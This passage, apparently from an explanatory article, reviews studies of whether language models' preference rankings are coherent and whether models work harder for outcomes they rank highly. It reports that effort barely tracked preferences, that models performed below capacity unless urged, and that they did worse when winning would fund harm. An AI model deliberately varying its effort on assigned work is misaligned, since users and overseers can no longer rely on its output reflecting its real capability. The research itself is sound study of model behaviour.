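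A mixture of several noisy rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. On the traffic dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers behaved like a mixture of about five rankings, while one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues describe the models as a "parliament of thoughts", similar to the example of the woman whose goals vote on how she spends her year.

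The pattern of answers alone can't establish that a model has several sets of values, because similar patterns appeared in answers to factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Presumably it was confused about the city's size rather than valuing it differently.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set of choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and only 13 of the 60 could. Any probabilities generated by Chawla and colleagues' mixture would pass that test. The two studies therefore suggest different conclusions, but they don't contradict each other, because they used different models and questions, and Chawla and colleagues showed only that a mixture often predicts better than one ranking.

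Even a model with one stable ranking may not try to bring about what it ranks highest. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is evidence that the rankings carry over to other questions about what to choose, but not that the models will act to get what they choose.

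Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They obtained seven models' rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

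Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because judges preferred the work they did when urged to make an effort 76.8 percent of the time. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

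These results are evidence against treating a ranking from forced choices as a set of terminal goals, since someone who wants an outcome for its own sake will normally work harder to bring it about. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing. They cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals of requests. The rankings may therefore affect what a model recommends or agrees to do without making it try harder.
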